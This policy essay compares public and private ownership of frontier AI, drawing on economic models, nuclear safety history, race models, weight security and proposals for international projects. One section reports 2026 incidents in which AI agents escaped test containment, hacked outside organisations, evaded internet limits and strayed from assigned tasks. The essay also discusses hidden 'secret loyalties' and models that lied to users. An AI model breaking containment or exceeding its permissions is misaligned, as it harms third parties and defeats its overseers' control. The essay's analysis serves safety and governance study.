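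Earlier chemistry tests focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem contains realistic questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

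That last result is the most useful for safety because it identifies a fault developers can work on. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret because Sehwag wanted to know how much a model helps a novice, and a model's score alone cannot show this. Researchers would also need to compare what novices achieve with and without the model, since a correct answer that anyone can find in a textbook adds little danger.

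The partnership divided the work sensibly in some respects. The government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of security risks, and Scale contributed its experience in building tests. Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn the answers in training. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, says the government must interpret the results and make the policy decisions. He also says Scale could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government chose.

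This offer is tempting for a centre with little money and few experienced staff. But people learn to test models largely by writing questions, discarding bad ones and arguing over ambiguous answers. If Scale's employees do most of that, CAISSI will gain tests but may not gain many people who can tell when a test is wrong. Scale also has its own interests. It sells services to the AI industry, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025. CAISSI could protect itself by insisting on its own copy of the questions, the right to change them and run them without Scale, and a place for its staff on the team that writes the next set.

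## Whether public or private owners run dangerous technology more safely

A contract for an AI system always leaves some qualities unspecified, and the system's owner decides how much effort to put into them. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built an economic model of this problem to work out when a government should provide a service itself and when to hire a private supplier. Their main example was prisons, but the model applies to any work whose quality a contract cannot fully describe. They add that a regulation is also an incomplete contract, so the same reasoning covers a regulated company that sells nothing to the government.

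### A model of unwritten quality

In the model, a contract fixes a basic service and its price. Nobody can list every useful change in advance, so the manager can put effort into two things the contract does not mention. Effort e lowers costs by c(e) but harms quality by b(e), as when a prison hires cheaper guards. Effort i improves quality by β(i), after deducting what the improvement costs to carry out. The effort itself is also a cost, so the net benefit to society is

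c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's permission and keeps the whole saving, while the public suffers the loss of quality. To profit from a quality improvement, the owner has to persuade the government to pay more, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The owner therefore maximises

c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i

A public manager needs the government's approval for either kind of change. They bargain over the net gain, so the manager has to take the harm to quality into account. But the government could also replace the manager and go on using some of the manager's ideas. The share it could not use without the manager is λ (lambda). The manager gets half of that share, and so maximises

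(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

Suppose that c = 6√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5. The table compares a service in which cost cutting does a lot of harm (b = 4√e) with one in which it does little (b = √e). The square roots keep the arithmetic simple, but they depart slightly from the model of Hart and colleagues, who assume that harm grows at least in proportion to effort.

| | Much harm, private | Much harm, public | Little harm, private | Little harm, public |
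|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs (e) | 9 | 0.06 | 9 | 0.39 |
| Effort on quality (i) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Savings (c) | 18 | 1.5 | 18 | 3.75 |
| Harm to quality (b) | 12 | 1 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Improvement in quality (β) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Net benefit | 0 | 2.2 | 9 | 4.5 |

The private owner keeps cutting until one more unit of effort saves only one unit of cost, which happens when 3/√e = 1, so e = 9. The owner ignores the harm from these cuts and so makes the same cuts in both services. Where cuts do a lot of harm, the 12 that the public loses in quality and the 10 that the owner spends on effort use up all the savings and improvements. The public manager gets only a quarter of any net gain and so puts very little effort into either cutting costs or improving quality. This is an advantage when most cuts are harmful, but otherwise it wastes potential gains. With these functions,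 public ownership is better if each dollar saved destroys more than about 52 cents' worth of quality.

Even when cuts do little harm, quality is slightly lower under private ownership, with a net improvement of 1 compared with about 1.4 under public ownership. Private ownership is better overall in that service only because it saves so much money. Someone who cared only about safety would choose public ownership in both services, even though it costs much more in one of them.

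AI safety depends partly on practices that are not written into contracts or laws, such as how long testers spend on a puzzling result, whether monitoring covers every machine on which a model runs, and whether managers listen to a junior engineer's doubts. A contract or law can require a safety report and a minimum score on a named test, but a developer can provide both while saving money on everything else.

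The example probably makes private ownership of AI look too good. Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves, but a skipped test that leads to a catastrophe would destroy more. If b = 8√e, the net benefit is −12 under private ownership and 1.75 under public ownership, because the public manager makes no cuts. If AI customers will not pay for safety they cannot see, the private owner in the example makes no safety improvements, and the net benefit falls by 3 in both services. In the model, competition gives private suppliers ideal incentives only if buyers can assess quality for themselves.

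Scarce expertise also affects λ, which should be close to 1 because a government cannot easily replace a safety team whose knowledge is mostly tacit. The public manager then works harder, and the net benefit under public ownership rises to 3.75 when cuts do a lot of harm and about 7.7 when they do little. However, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes this part of the model. It traces public managers' weak incentives to their lack of control and to governments' readiness to cover their losses, not to how easily a government can replace them. If so, scarce experts in a government laboratory might still have little reason to push for better methods.

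The case for public ownership depends on what the government wants. A public manager takes harm into account only because the government does. Officials who mainly wanted to beat a foreign rival might approve the same safety cuts a private owner would make.

Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for weapons, because a contract can state how a weapon must perform and innovation is very important. They would have the government conduct foreign policy itself, because events are too unpredictable for a contract to cover. A frontier model resembles both cases, because a government can specify how well the model should find software flaws but not how it should behave in a situation nobody has imagined.

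Their evidence on prisons is thin. In a Tennessee review of three prisons, the private one reported 214 injuries to staff and prisoners over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at the two state prisons. But the state rated all three highly and thought they might have recorded injuries differently. The records on dangerous technologies are larger and cover longer periods.

### US reactors before and after their sale

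For decades, regulated utilities ran American nuclear power plants, and regulators set electricity prices high enough to cover the utilities' approved costs. Starting in the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

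Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the two groups of reactors using difference-in-differences. She measured how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold and subtracted the change at the others, so that an industry-wide improvement would not look like an effect of the sales. For example, if incidents fell from four a year to two at sold reactors and from four to three at the rest, the estimated effect would be one fewer incident a year. She also allowed for differences in the reactors' size and technology.

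Safety was, if anything, better after the reactors were sold. Hausman found fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure among workers, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also ran more of the time, which could have led to more incidents. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) associates deregulation and mergers with a 10% increase in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer and shorter shutdowns.

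Hausman thinks the new owners took more care because a shutdown costs them money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour brings in about $960,000 a day, and nothing while it is shut down. A utility whose prices depend on its costs loses less money during a shutdown.

The finding that the sales made reactors safer may not hold up. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalyzed emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods. The estimated effect of the sales became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The studies give little reason to think that the sales made reactors less safe, but only weak evidence that the sales made them safer.

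The reactor sales are also better evidence about different kinds of private ownership than about private versus public ownership. A "public utility" provides a public service but can be privately owned, and *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) explains that the reactors that were not sold belonged either to regulated private companies or to government-owned utilities. The sales therefore mainly show what happens when an owner's income depends on how well the plant runs. Benson extended the analysis of reliability to almost all the world's reactors and found large improvements after reform in the United States and Canada, but modest ones or none elsewhere. Reliability is not the same as safety, but this result is a reason not to expect the same effect in every country.

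Shared expertise may explain part of the American improvement. After the sales and mergers, the three largest companies controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity, according to Davis and Wolfram. A company with many reactors can send people who have solved a problem at one plant to its other plants, while a utility with a single reactor has to learn by itself. Public ownership can offer the same advantage. Benson cites a 1993 study that attributed France's better reliability at the time to standard designs and a national monopoly, which made it easier to pass on lessons. But the monopoly did not keep France ahead between 2009 and 2018, when American reactors were available 92% of the time and French ones only 73%.

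Regulation probably matters more than either explanation. Hausman warns that her result depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without such a regulator, an owner could keep earning money from a reactor in poor condition. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry also set up its own inspection body, partly because every owner would suffer if one plant had a disaster.

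None of this evidence covers the worst accidents, which are too rare to measure. Commercial incentives to prevent them are also weaker, because the law limits what an owner has to pay after a catastrophe. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, point out that the company that owned the reactor at Three Mile Island may have lost more than the public did. A company in that position has good reason to prevent an accident. But the damage outside the plant at Chernobyl was far more than any private owner could have paid for.

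AI companies also lose money when a failure forces them to withdraw a model. But no regulator inspects frontier models while they run and orders the unsafe ones to stop. A developer can keep selling a model with a hidden fault until the fault causes visible trouble, so the reactor owners' good record is a poor guide to how AI companies will behave without similar regulation.

### Public and private owners under the same law

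Power plants, hospitals and water utilities allow a more direct comparison, because public and private owners do the same work under the same rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how well public and private owners obeyed two US environmental laws. Its Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Its Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013.

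They controlled for local characteristics such as poverty and unemployment, differences between states and years, and each owner's recent violations. The table gives the differences in violations as percentages of the average.

| Outcome | Public owners compared with private owners |
|---|---|
| Any failure to comply with the air rules | 9% more likely |
| Status as a high-priority violator of the air rules | 20% more likely |
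| Health violations of the water rules | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations of the water rules | 29% more |
| A fine after breaking the air rules | About 20% less likely |
| Formal enforcement after breaking the water rules | 3 percentage points less likely, but not statistically significant |

The monitoring violations are the most relevant to AI. A utility commits one when its staff take too few water samples, analyse them badly or report the results late, and skipping a required test of an AI model would be a similar failure. Konisky and Teodoro consider these violations a better sign of how ownership affects management than health violations, which may result from a polluted river.

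Public managers often have to ask politicians for the money to comply with regulations, while a private company can more easily raise its prices. Regulators also have less power over a public owner. If a regulator fines a city's water department, the residents it is trying to protect pay the fine, and it cannot easily close the only hospital in a town. A public agency may have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

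The differences between public and private owners are moderate, and the two groups may differ in ways the controls did not capture. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility covered by the air rules, public owners still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Pollution offences are also very different from a disaster that a national laboratory would be desperate to avoid.

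Still, this is better evidence about public and private owners than the reactor sales provide, and it counts against a common hope for nationalized AI. A regulator might find it harder to enforce safety rules in a government laboratory than in a company, especially if the President considered the laboratory essential to national defence. Konisky and Teodoro quote a 1977 essay in which James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that people who want more regulation may need to leave daily management to the private sector.

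### Nuclear weapons plants

The US Atomic Energy Commission was even closer to the operations it was supposed to keep safe. Until 1975 it was the main federal agency protecting the public from civilian nuclear power (Walker 1997), while it also promoted the industry. It had still more control over weapons production, because it owned most of the plants, ordered their products and set their safety rules. When Congress split the commission, civilian reactors got a separate regulator. The weapons plants passed to agencies that still supervised themselves, and from 1977 they belonged to the Department of Energy.

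Rocky Flats, near Denver, began making plutonium cores for nuclear bombs in 1952. The government owned the plant, and Dow Chemical ran it until Rockwell International took over in 1975. In May 1969 plutonium caught fire in one of the main buildings and did tens of millions of dollars in damage. Scientists from outside the plant then tested soil beyond the fence and found plutonium, much of it from waste drums that had leaked for years before the fire. The government's Atomic Energy Commission employed many of the country's best nuclear specialists, but the neighbours learned of the contamination because other scientists were free to collect soil and publish the results.

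In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats. Production stopped that year and never fully resumed. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The company was responsible for how it handled the waste, but the government owned the site throughout and could have ordered changes. Its demand for warheads gave it a reason not to interrupt production.

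Fully private plants in the same industry also had a bad record. In *Forgotten Exposures*, Makhijani, Franke and Zerriffi (2000) estimated that many workers at three privately owned factories that processed uranium for weapons in the 1940s and 1950s received far more radiation than the standards of the time allowed. In 2000 a White House report found "credible evidence" that nuclear weapons workers might have a higher risk of illness (Cram, 2016, *Living in Dose*).

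These plants had different owners but the same customer, which wanted weapons quickly and kept much of the work secret. No independent body regularly checked their safety. Congress later created one for the government's sites, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It began work in late 1989 (Blaine, 2019, *Oversight of Worker Safety by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*), 44 years after the first plutonium bomb. This history is a warning about an AI project whose sponsor would also be its only customer and its safety regulator, whether or not a contractor ran the laboratory.

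### Naval reactors and Chernobyl

The US government has also run dangerous technology very safely. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. Since then, by the Navy's count, Navy ships have operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. That record gives a standard 95% upper limit on the accident rate of about 3/7,000, or one accident per 2,300 reactor-years. The Navy's accident count excludes minor leaks. Two of its nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss.

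A single office, shared by the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for naval reactors from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it for more than three decades and personally interviewed the officers who applied to join. New operators study in classrooms for about six months, then train on a working reactor for another six. The director now normally serves for eight years, much longer than most military appointments, so he has to deal with the results of his decisions. The office's representatives at laboratories and shipyards report directly to headquarters.

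Private companies build the US Navy's nuclear-powered ships, make reactor components and run the government's two naval reactor laboratories. But officials at the naval reactor programme's headquarters know enough to challenge the companies' engineers and have the authority to refuse their work. NASA's managers lacked that knowledge, that authority or both before the loss of *Columbia*, and the board that investigated the accident cited the naval programme as a model.

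A public AI project could copy the Navy's long appointments, practical training and strong technical headquarters, but it would struggle to recreate the conditions in which the Navy uses them. Reactor designs change slowly, so an officer's training remains useful for years, and engineers understand the physics well. An AI developer may replace its best model within months and often cannot explain how that model works. The Navy also has a reason to be cautious, because a serious accident could lead foreign governments to close their ports to its ships.

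The Soviet government owned the Chernobyl power plant in Ukraine, where a reactor exploded during a safety test in April 1986. About 30 people died within months. Lowering the control rods should reduce a reactor's power, but in this design it could briefly increase power under certain conditions. Specialists had noticed the effect in 1983 at another Soviet plant. The designers told the other plants and promised changes, but had not made them by 1986. The operating instructions at Chernobyl did not adequately warn of the effect. An international panel of experts described this history in 1992 and also found that the authorities had failed to pass on lessons from a 1975 accident near Leningrad.

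Soviet specialists knew about the danger of their reactors, and no shareholders or competitors were pressing them to hide it. But their knowledge did not reach the operators in a usable form, and the regulator was too weak to insist on repairs. In the American naval programme, the office that understands a reactor's design also sets the rules for its operators. Both governments owned their reactors, so ownership cannot explain the difference in safety. The authority of technical staff and the flow of information between them explain it much better.

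### The AI companies' record in 2026

Two private AI developers failed to contain their models during tests. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on computers it believed were isolated. Hundreds of the agents took part in breaking out and attacking Hugging Face, an outside company. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during badly configured tests. Some of those break-ins had happened months earlier.

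All of these break-ins happened during tests meant to measure dangerous abilities. The companies had people who could design such tests, but they failed to run them safely, because they neither contained the models nor quickly noticed that something was wrong. A new government laboratory would have even less practice at running such tests, although it might be under less pressure to run so many so quickly.

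The companies also stopped some work at some cost to themselves. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a much broader pause in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It reportedly also shelved a model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned tasks. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks.

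These pauses show that private companies do sometimes slow down. But most followed incidents that had embarrassed the company or seemed likely to, so the company had a selfish reason to pause, just as a reactor owner has a selfish reason to avoid a costly shutdown. We can learn little from them about how companies treat a quiet warning from their own staff. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

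In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it might continue if it had no significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But anyone who had relied on the old promise had no way to enforce it. In the ownership model, the owner controls whatever the contract leaves open, and a company that writes its own safety policy also controls the policy.

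### The missing public developer

Nobody can say whether a government would have done better in 2026, because no government is known to have trained a frontier model. The Swiss, Spanish and Singaporean models have caused no comparable incidents, but they are far less capable, so this is not evidence that they were managed better. The UK's AI Security Institute handles frontier models, but it does not train them or serve millions of customers.

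Comparing incident counts would be misleading even if a public developer existed. A company that runs a million agents will probably have more incidents than a laboratory that runs a thousand, and a company that watches its agents closely will find more of the incidents that occur. A fair comparison would need incidents per unit of use, for models of similar ability and under the same reporting rules.

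A comparison would also need time. Suppose a private developer averages two serious incidents a year and a new public laboratory averages one. If incidents occur independently and at random, there is about a 39% chance that the public laboratory will have at least as many as the private developer in its first year. If it did have fewer, the reason might be a good director or a slower schedule rather than public ownership. Hausman's estimates were imprecise even with roughly 50 reactors in each group and years of data, and a comparison of AI developers would have far fewer cases because only about five American companies build leading frontier models.

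Governments could make a later comparison possible by requiring private developers to start reporting incidents and near misses now, in a standard form, along with how much their systems were used over the same period. The reactor studies were possible only because operators had been reporting incidents for years before the plants were sold.

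## Secrecy, rivalry and the number of projects

A government could run several competing AI projects, and private development could be concentrated in one company, although people who argue about who should own AI development often assume the opposite. The Soviet state owned the design bureaus of both Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomei, which competed for money with rival plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon. AT&T, a private company, had a near-monopoly on telephone service in the United States for much of the twentieth century.

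| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Public owner** | The Manhattan Project | The Soviet space bureaus; the US weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore |
| **Private owner** | AT&T's telephone network before its break-up in 1984 | The US frontier AI developers in 2026 |

Some of the benefits people expect from a government project would come from having only one project. For example, a private monopoly could also have a single set of rules for pausing. A government could create a monopoly without owning it, by using the powers over chips that Hastings-Woodhouse describes to supply a single private company. Under Senator Sanders's bill, by contrast, the public would own half of each large AI company, but the companies would keep competing.

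### What a single Western project would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leader. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who call the paper a rough research note, expect this to change how hard developers race, how much power one group holds, and how easily a thief could steal the models.

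A single project could stop to run more tests without a Western competitor overtaking it. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could slow a race between companies. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They can look for faults in a rival's model, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

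The effect of merging American projects on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous level of ability in 24 months and China in 30. The United States could then pause for up to six months and keep its lead. If pooling its chips cut the American time to 18 months and China did not react, the pause could last up to a year. If China reacted by finishing in 22 months, the pause could last only four months. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project, and China might try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan. Pausing might be politically difficult for a project meant to beat China, however large its lead.

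Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company has now, closer ties to the government and less reason to sell its best models. In the worst case, a small group could use it to seize permanent control of the country. Lawmakers could limit the project, but the people running it might ignore those limits once it was powerful enough. A company with competitors is restrained by competition as well as the law, because it loses customers if it stops selling good models.

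Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a single project would leave fewer people with both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice. A specialist at one AI company can now study another's released models and has a commercial reason to publicise their flaws. After a merger, that specialist would work for the project or lose access to frontier models. A researcher who resigned in protest could not join a rival, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. Outsiders might miss faults such as a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency of an AI system to serve its developers or some small group. However, Hadshar and Davidson concede that fierce competition could also make secret loyalties easier to install, because it gives chief executives an excuse to skip checks.

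They tentatively conclude that centralization is probably bad overall because it would concentrate power. They are surer that nobody should be confident it would be good. They also think the difference between a well-run and a badly run project matters more than the number of projects. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought AI was much more likely to take control might accept more concentrated human power in exchange for fewer developers.

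### More chances of a fatal error

In the online discussion of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a reader argued that each additional project adds risk even if nobody is racing. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe and others are catastrophic, so more projects mean more draws. He thinks destruction is easier than defence, so one catastrophic ball could outweigh several safe ones. If each project has an independent 5% risk of disaster, the chance that at least one of five projects goes wrong is about 23%.

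Davidson replied that a single good project might save the rest by discovering a reliable alignment method, or by producing such clear evidence of danger that governments and competitors changed course. If each of five projects has an independent 40% chance of solving alignment, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, but the chance that all five succeed is only 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Whether five projects are safer than one therefore depends on whether one success is enough to protect everyone or one failure is enough to destroy everyone.

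Davidson thinks the possibility of one success matters more at current levels of AI ability, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending civilisation. His critic doubts that companies would give valuable methods to competitors. The critic later added that companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and that customers, including himself, had used them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case for consumer pressure. By then he had also become more worried about racing, and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

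Neither calculation quite fits AI development. Companies use similar training methods, so their failures would probably be related. If all five shared the same unnoticed flaw, a second project would add little risk and no protection. A single project could also draw many times, since developers train a series of models. The benefit of a merger is that one group would have the authority to examine each model before training the next, which helps only if the group can recognise a bad one.

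Other readers thought a merger would slow AI down considerably. One blamed the slow progress of nuclear fusion on a faction that won most of the government's money for about half a century and spent it on one type of large reactor, neglecting other designs. Another replied that the materials and electronics for fusion were not good enough until recently. Slower progress could give safety researchers more time, but a single project could settle on the wrong safety method and stop funding the alternatives.

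### One project for initial training only

A more promising design in the online discussion would centralize only part of the work. A single project would handle pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The project would also test the model for catastrophic risks and do any further training those tests required. The law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five private companies would then adapt the model, build products, sell access and test each product for its intended use.

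The companies could not race to train larger models, and the project could not charge the public monopoly prices or use commercial profits for political lobbying. This arrangement would also be better for safety expertise than a full merger, because engineers at several companies would retrain the same model and might find faults its makers had missed. If two companies found the same odd behaviour, they would have good reason to look for its cause in the original training.

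But developers now use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning after pre-training, which can give a model important new abilities, so the companies could race at that stage unless the law limited it too. Specialists in pre-training would have only one employer. The project would also have to either give the companies its weights, which would create several more places where they could be stolen, or let the companies train the model on the project's machines, which would let the project see and control much of their work.

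### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. It applies equally to companies, government laboratories and countries. With two teams, it works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ (mu).
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
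- The team with the higher c − s builds AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 neither team cares who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

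Suppose first that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and both choose safety s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains ε × se/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

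s = µ/(2e)

up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 1 and complete hostility, each team chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If hostility falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e). The stronger team always wins, but it takes large risks when its own capability is low, because it fears its rival is stronger. At e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

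If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends on the size of its lead, Δ (delta). To overtake, the other team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, for an expected value of s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which overtaking is not worth the risk. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.3 at full hostility (e = 1) and 0.6 at half hostility (e = 0.5), while in a tie it takes no precautions.

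| What the teams know (µ = 1) | Chance of disaster at e = 1 | Chance of disaster at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Less hostility makes every case safer. Ignorance is safest, because neither team can discover that it is weak or that the race is close. Once the teams know something, though, more knowledge does not always increase the risk. At half hostility, public information is safer than private information, because a leader who can see a comfortable lead has no need to cut corners on safety.

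More teams usually mean a higher chance of disaster. When teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, and hostility is full, the chance at µ = 1 rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. More teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ = 5 and hostility at e = 0.5, the chance falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in this case and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

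In the model, any team can be completely safe if it gives up enough speed. A team without a rival would choose s = 1 and could never fail. This does not show that a real single project would be safe, because its staff might want to be careful but not know how. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in the urn argument a later team can still do so. The model also leaves out regulators and agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues think friendlier teams could agree to take fewer risks than the equilibrium predicts.

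The model also covers only information about capability, so it doesn't imply that developers should hide faults from one another. A developer may be tempted to hurry if it learns that a rival's AI is about to overtake its own, but learning that a common training method produces deceptive models helps it avoid a disaster. Some test results reveal both capabilities and faults, which is one reason companies and evaluators argue over what to publish.

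### Secret development and the people who could find flaws

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects the first company to build AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research. Only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few technical teams would know what the newest system could do. Alignment researchers elsewhere would still be studying weaker models, without knowing which problems had become urgent.

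A secret project at Anthropic would exclude about 93% of the world's technical safety staff, according to the informal count of safety specialists from September 2025. If the government merged the teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, about 86% would still be outside, though the government could recruit some of them.

The excluded researchers are also more likely to disagree with the project's assumptions. People who have spent a year on one alignment method may read an ambiguous test as a success, and their managers may want them to. Kokotajlo also worries about power, because the few people who knew about the system would make decisions for everyone else before the public could object. He wants developers to tell outsiders what their systems can do and why they believe the systems are safe.

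This argument applies to both companies and governments, but a government can enforce secrecy more strongly by classifying results and prosecuting people who reveal them. Its clearance rules also further limit who can review the work. Outside scientists could discover the contamination at Rocky Flats by collecting soil, but they can't test a model if they don't know it exists.

### Protecting the weights

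The security case for secrecy starts with the risk that someone will steal a model's weights, the product of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A foreign government that obtained them might close most of a rival's lead overnight, and a careful developer would lose the time it had hoped to spend on safety. Aschenbrenner wants to put development under government security largely because of this danger.

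*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the most detailed public study of the theft of model weights. It describes 38 ways to steal them, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown flaw in software. It also defines five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought that reaching level 5 would require help from national security agencies and years of further work.

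Several of RAND's recommendations would reduce the number of people who can examine a model closely. For example, RAND recommends that developers keep copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and give fewer employees access to them. But it also recommends that they hire outside teams to attack their defences, and harden the software through which people use the weights. If that software were good enough, a researcher could run an experiment on a model without being able to copy it.

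It is unclear whether a single project would be harder to steal from. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to have better security but to attract earlier and more determined attacks. It could also employ more people than the companies it replaced. If three companies with 100 employees each became a government project with 1,000, a spy would have more people to try to recruit.

A reader in the online discussion used invented numbers to show the danger of having several targets. If an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the model from one central project and a 33% chance of stealing one from each of three companies, the chance of at least one theft from the companies is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Each company would have to reduce the attacker's chance to about 21% for the three together to be as safe as the single project. The calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently and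 that any of the three models is equally worth stealing. A co-author of the post replied that what matters is whether each company's security is good enough, and expected that the government could bring two to five projects to RAND's security level 4, and perhaps level 5.

Model weights and safety findings need different levels of secrecy. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release, but the UK institute tested it and published what it could do, so outsiders learned about the danger without getting the weights. But a report on why a training method fails may also teach a competitor how the method works, and announcing a powerful model shows thieves which developer to target. Developers can delay publishing such details or share them with a small group of outside specialists. These risks don't require them to hide the model's existence or the fact that it failed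 a safety test.

### One project under several governments

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* accepts the case for a temporary monopoly but would put it under several governments, so that no single country controls superintelligence. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's American member was a private company, Comsat. The new organisation would own the AI models and hire one or more companies to develop them, which means many specialists could stay with their current employers.

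The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to chipmaking (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). Members would need the organisation's approval to use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model, about 50 times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. Other countries could join, and countries that followed the rules without joining would still receive some of the profits.

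Unlike the partners in Belfield's allied project, the members would have real votes, in proportion to their shares:

| Shareholder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders, together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies | 23% |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as which company to hire and when to deploy a model or release its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes. Companies that buy shares get no votes, however. If they bought the whole 23% and every other shareholder could vote, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or about 68%, just enough to make major decisions alone. The plan's summary prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

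Control over the machines would give the smaller founders more protection. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, perhaps with Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, this method hides a key as the height at which a straight line crosses an axis, and gives each country a different point on the line. Any two countries can draw the line and find the key, but one country learns nothing about the key from its own point. A higher-degree curve can require more countries to cooperate. This protects the weights in storage, but the machines must decrypt them to run the model.

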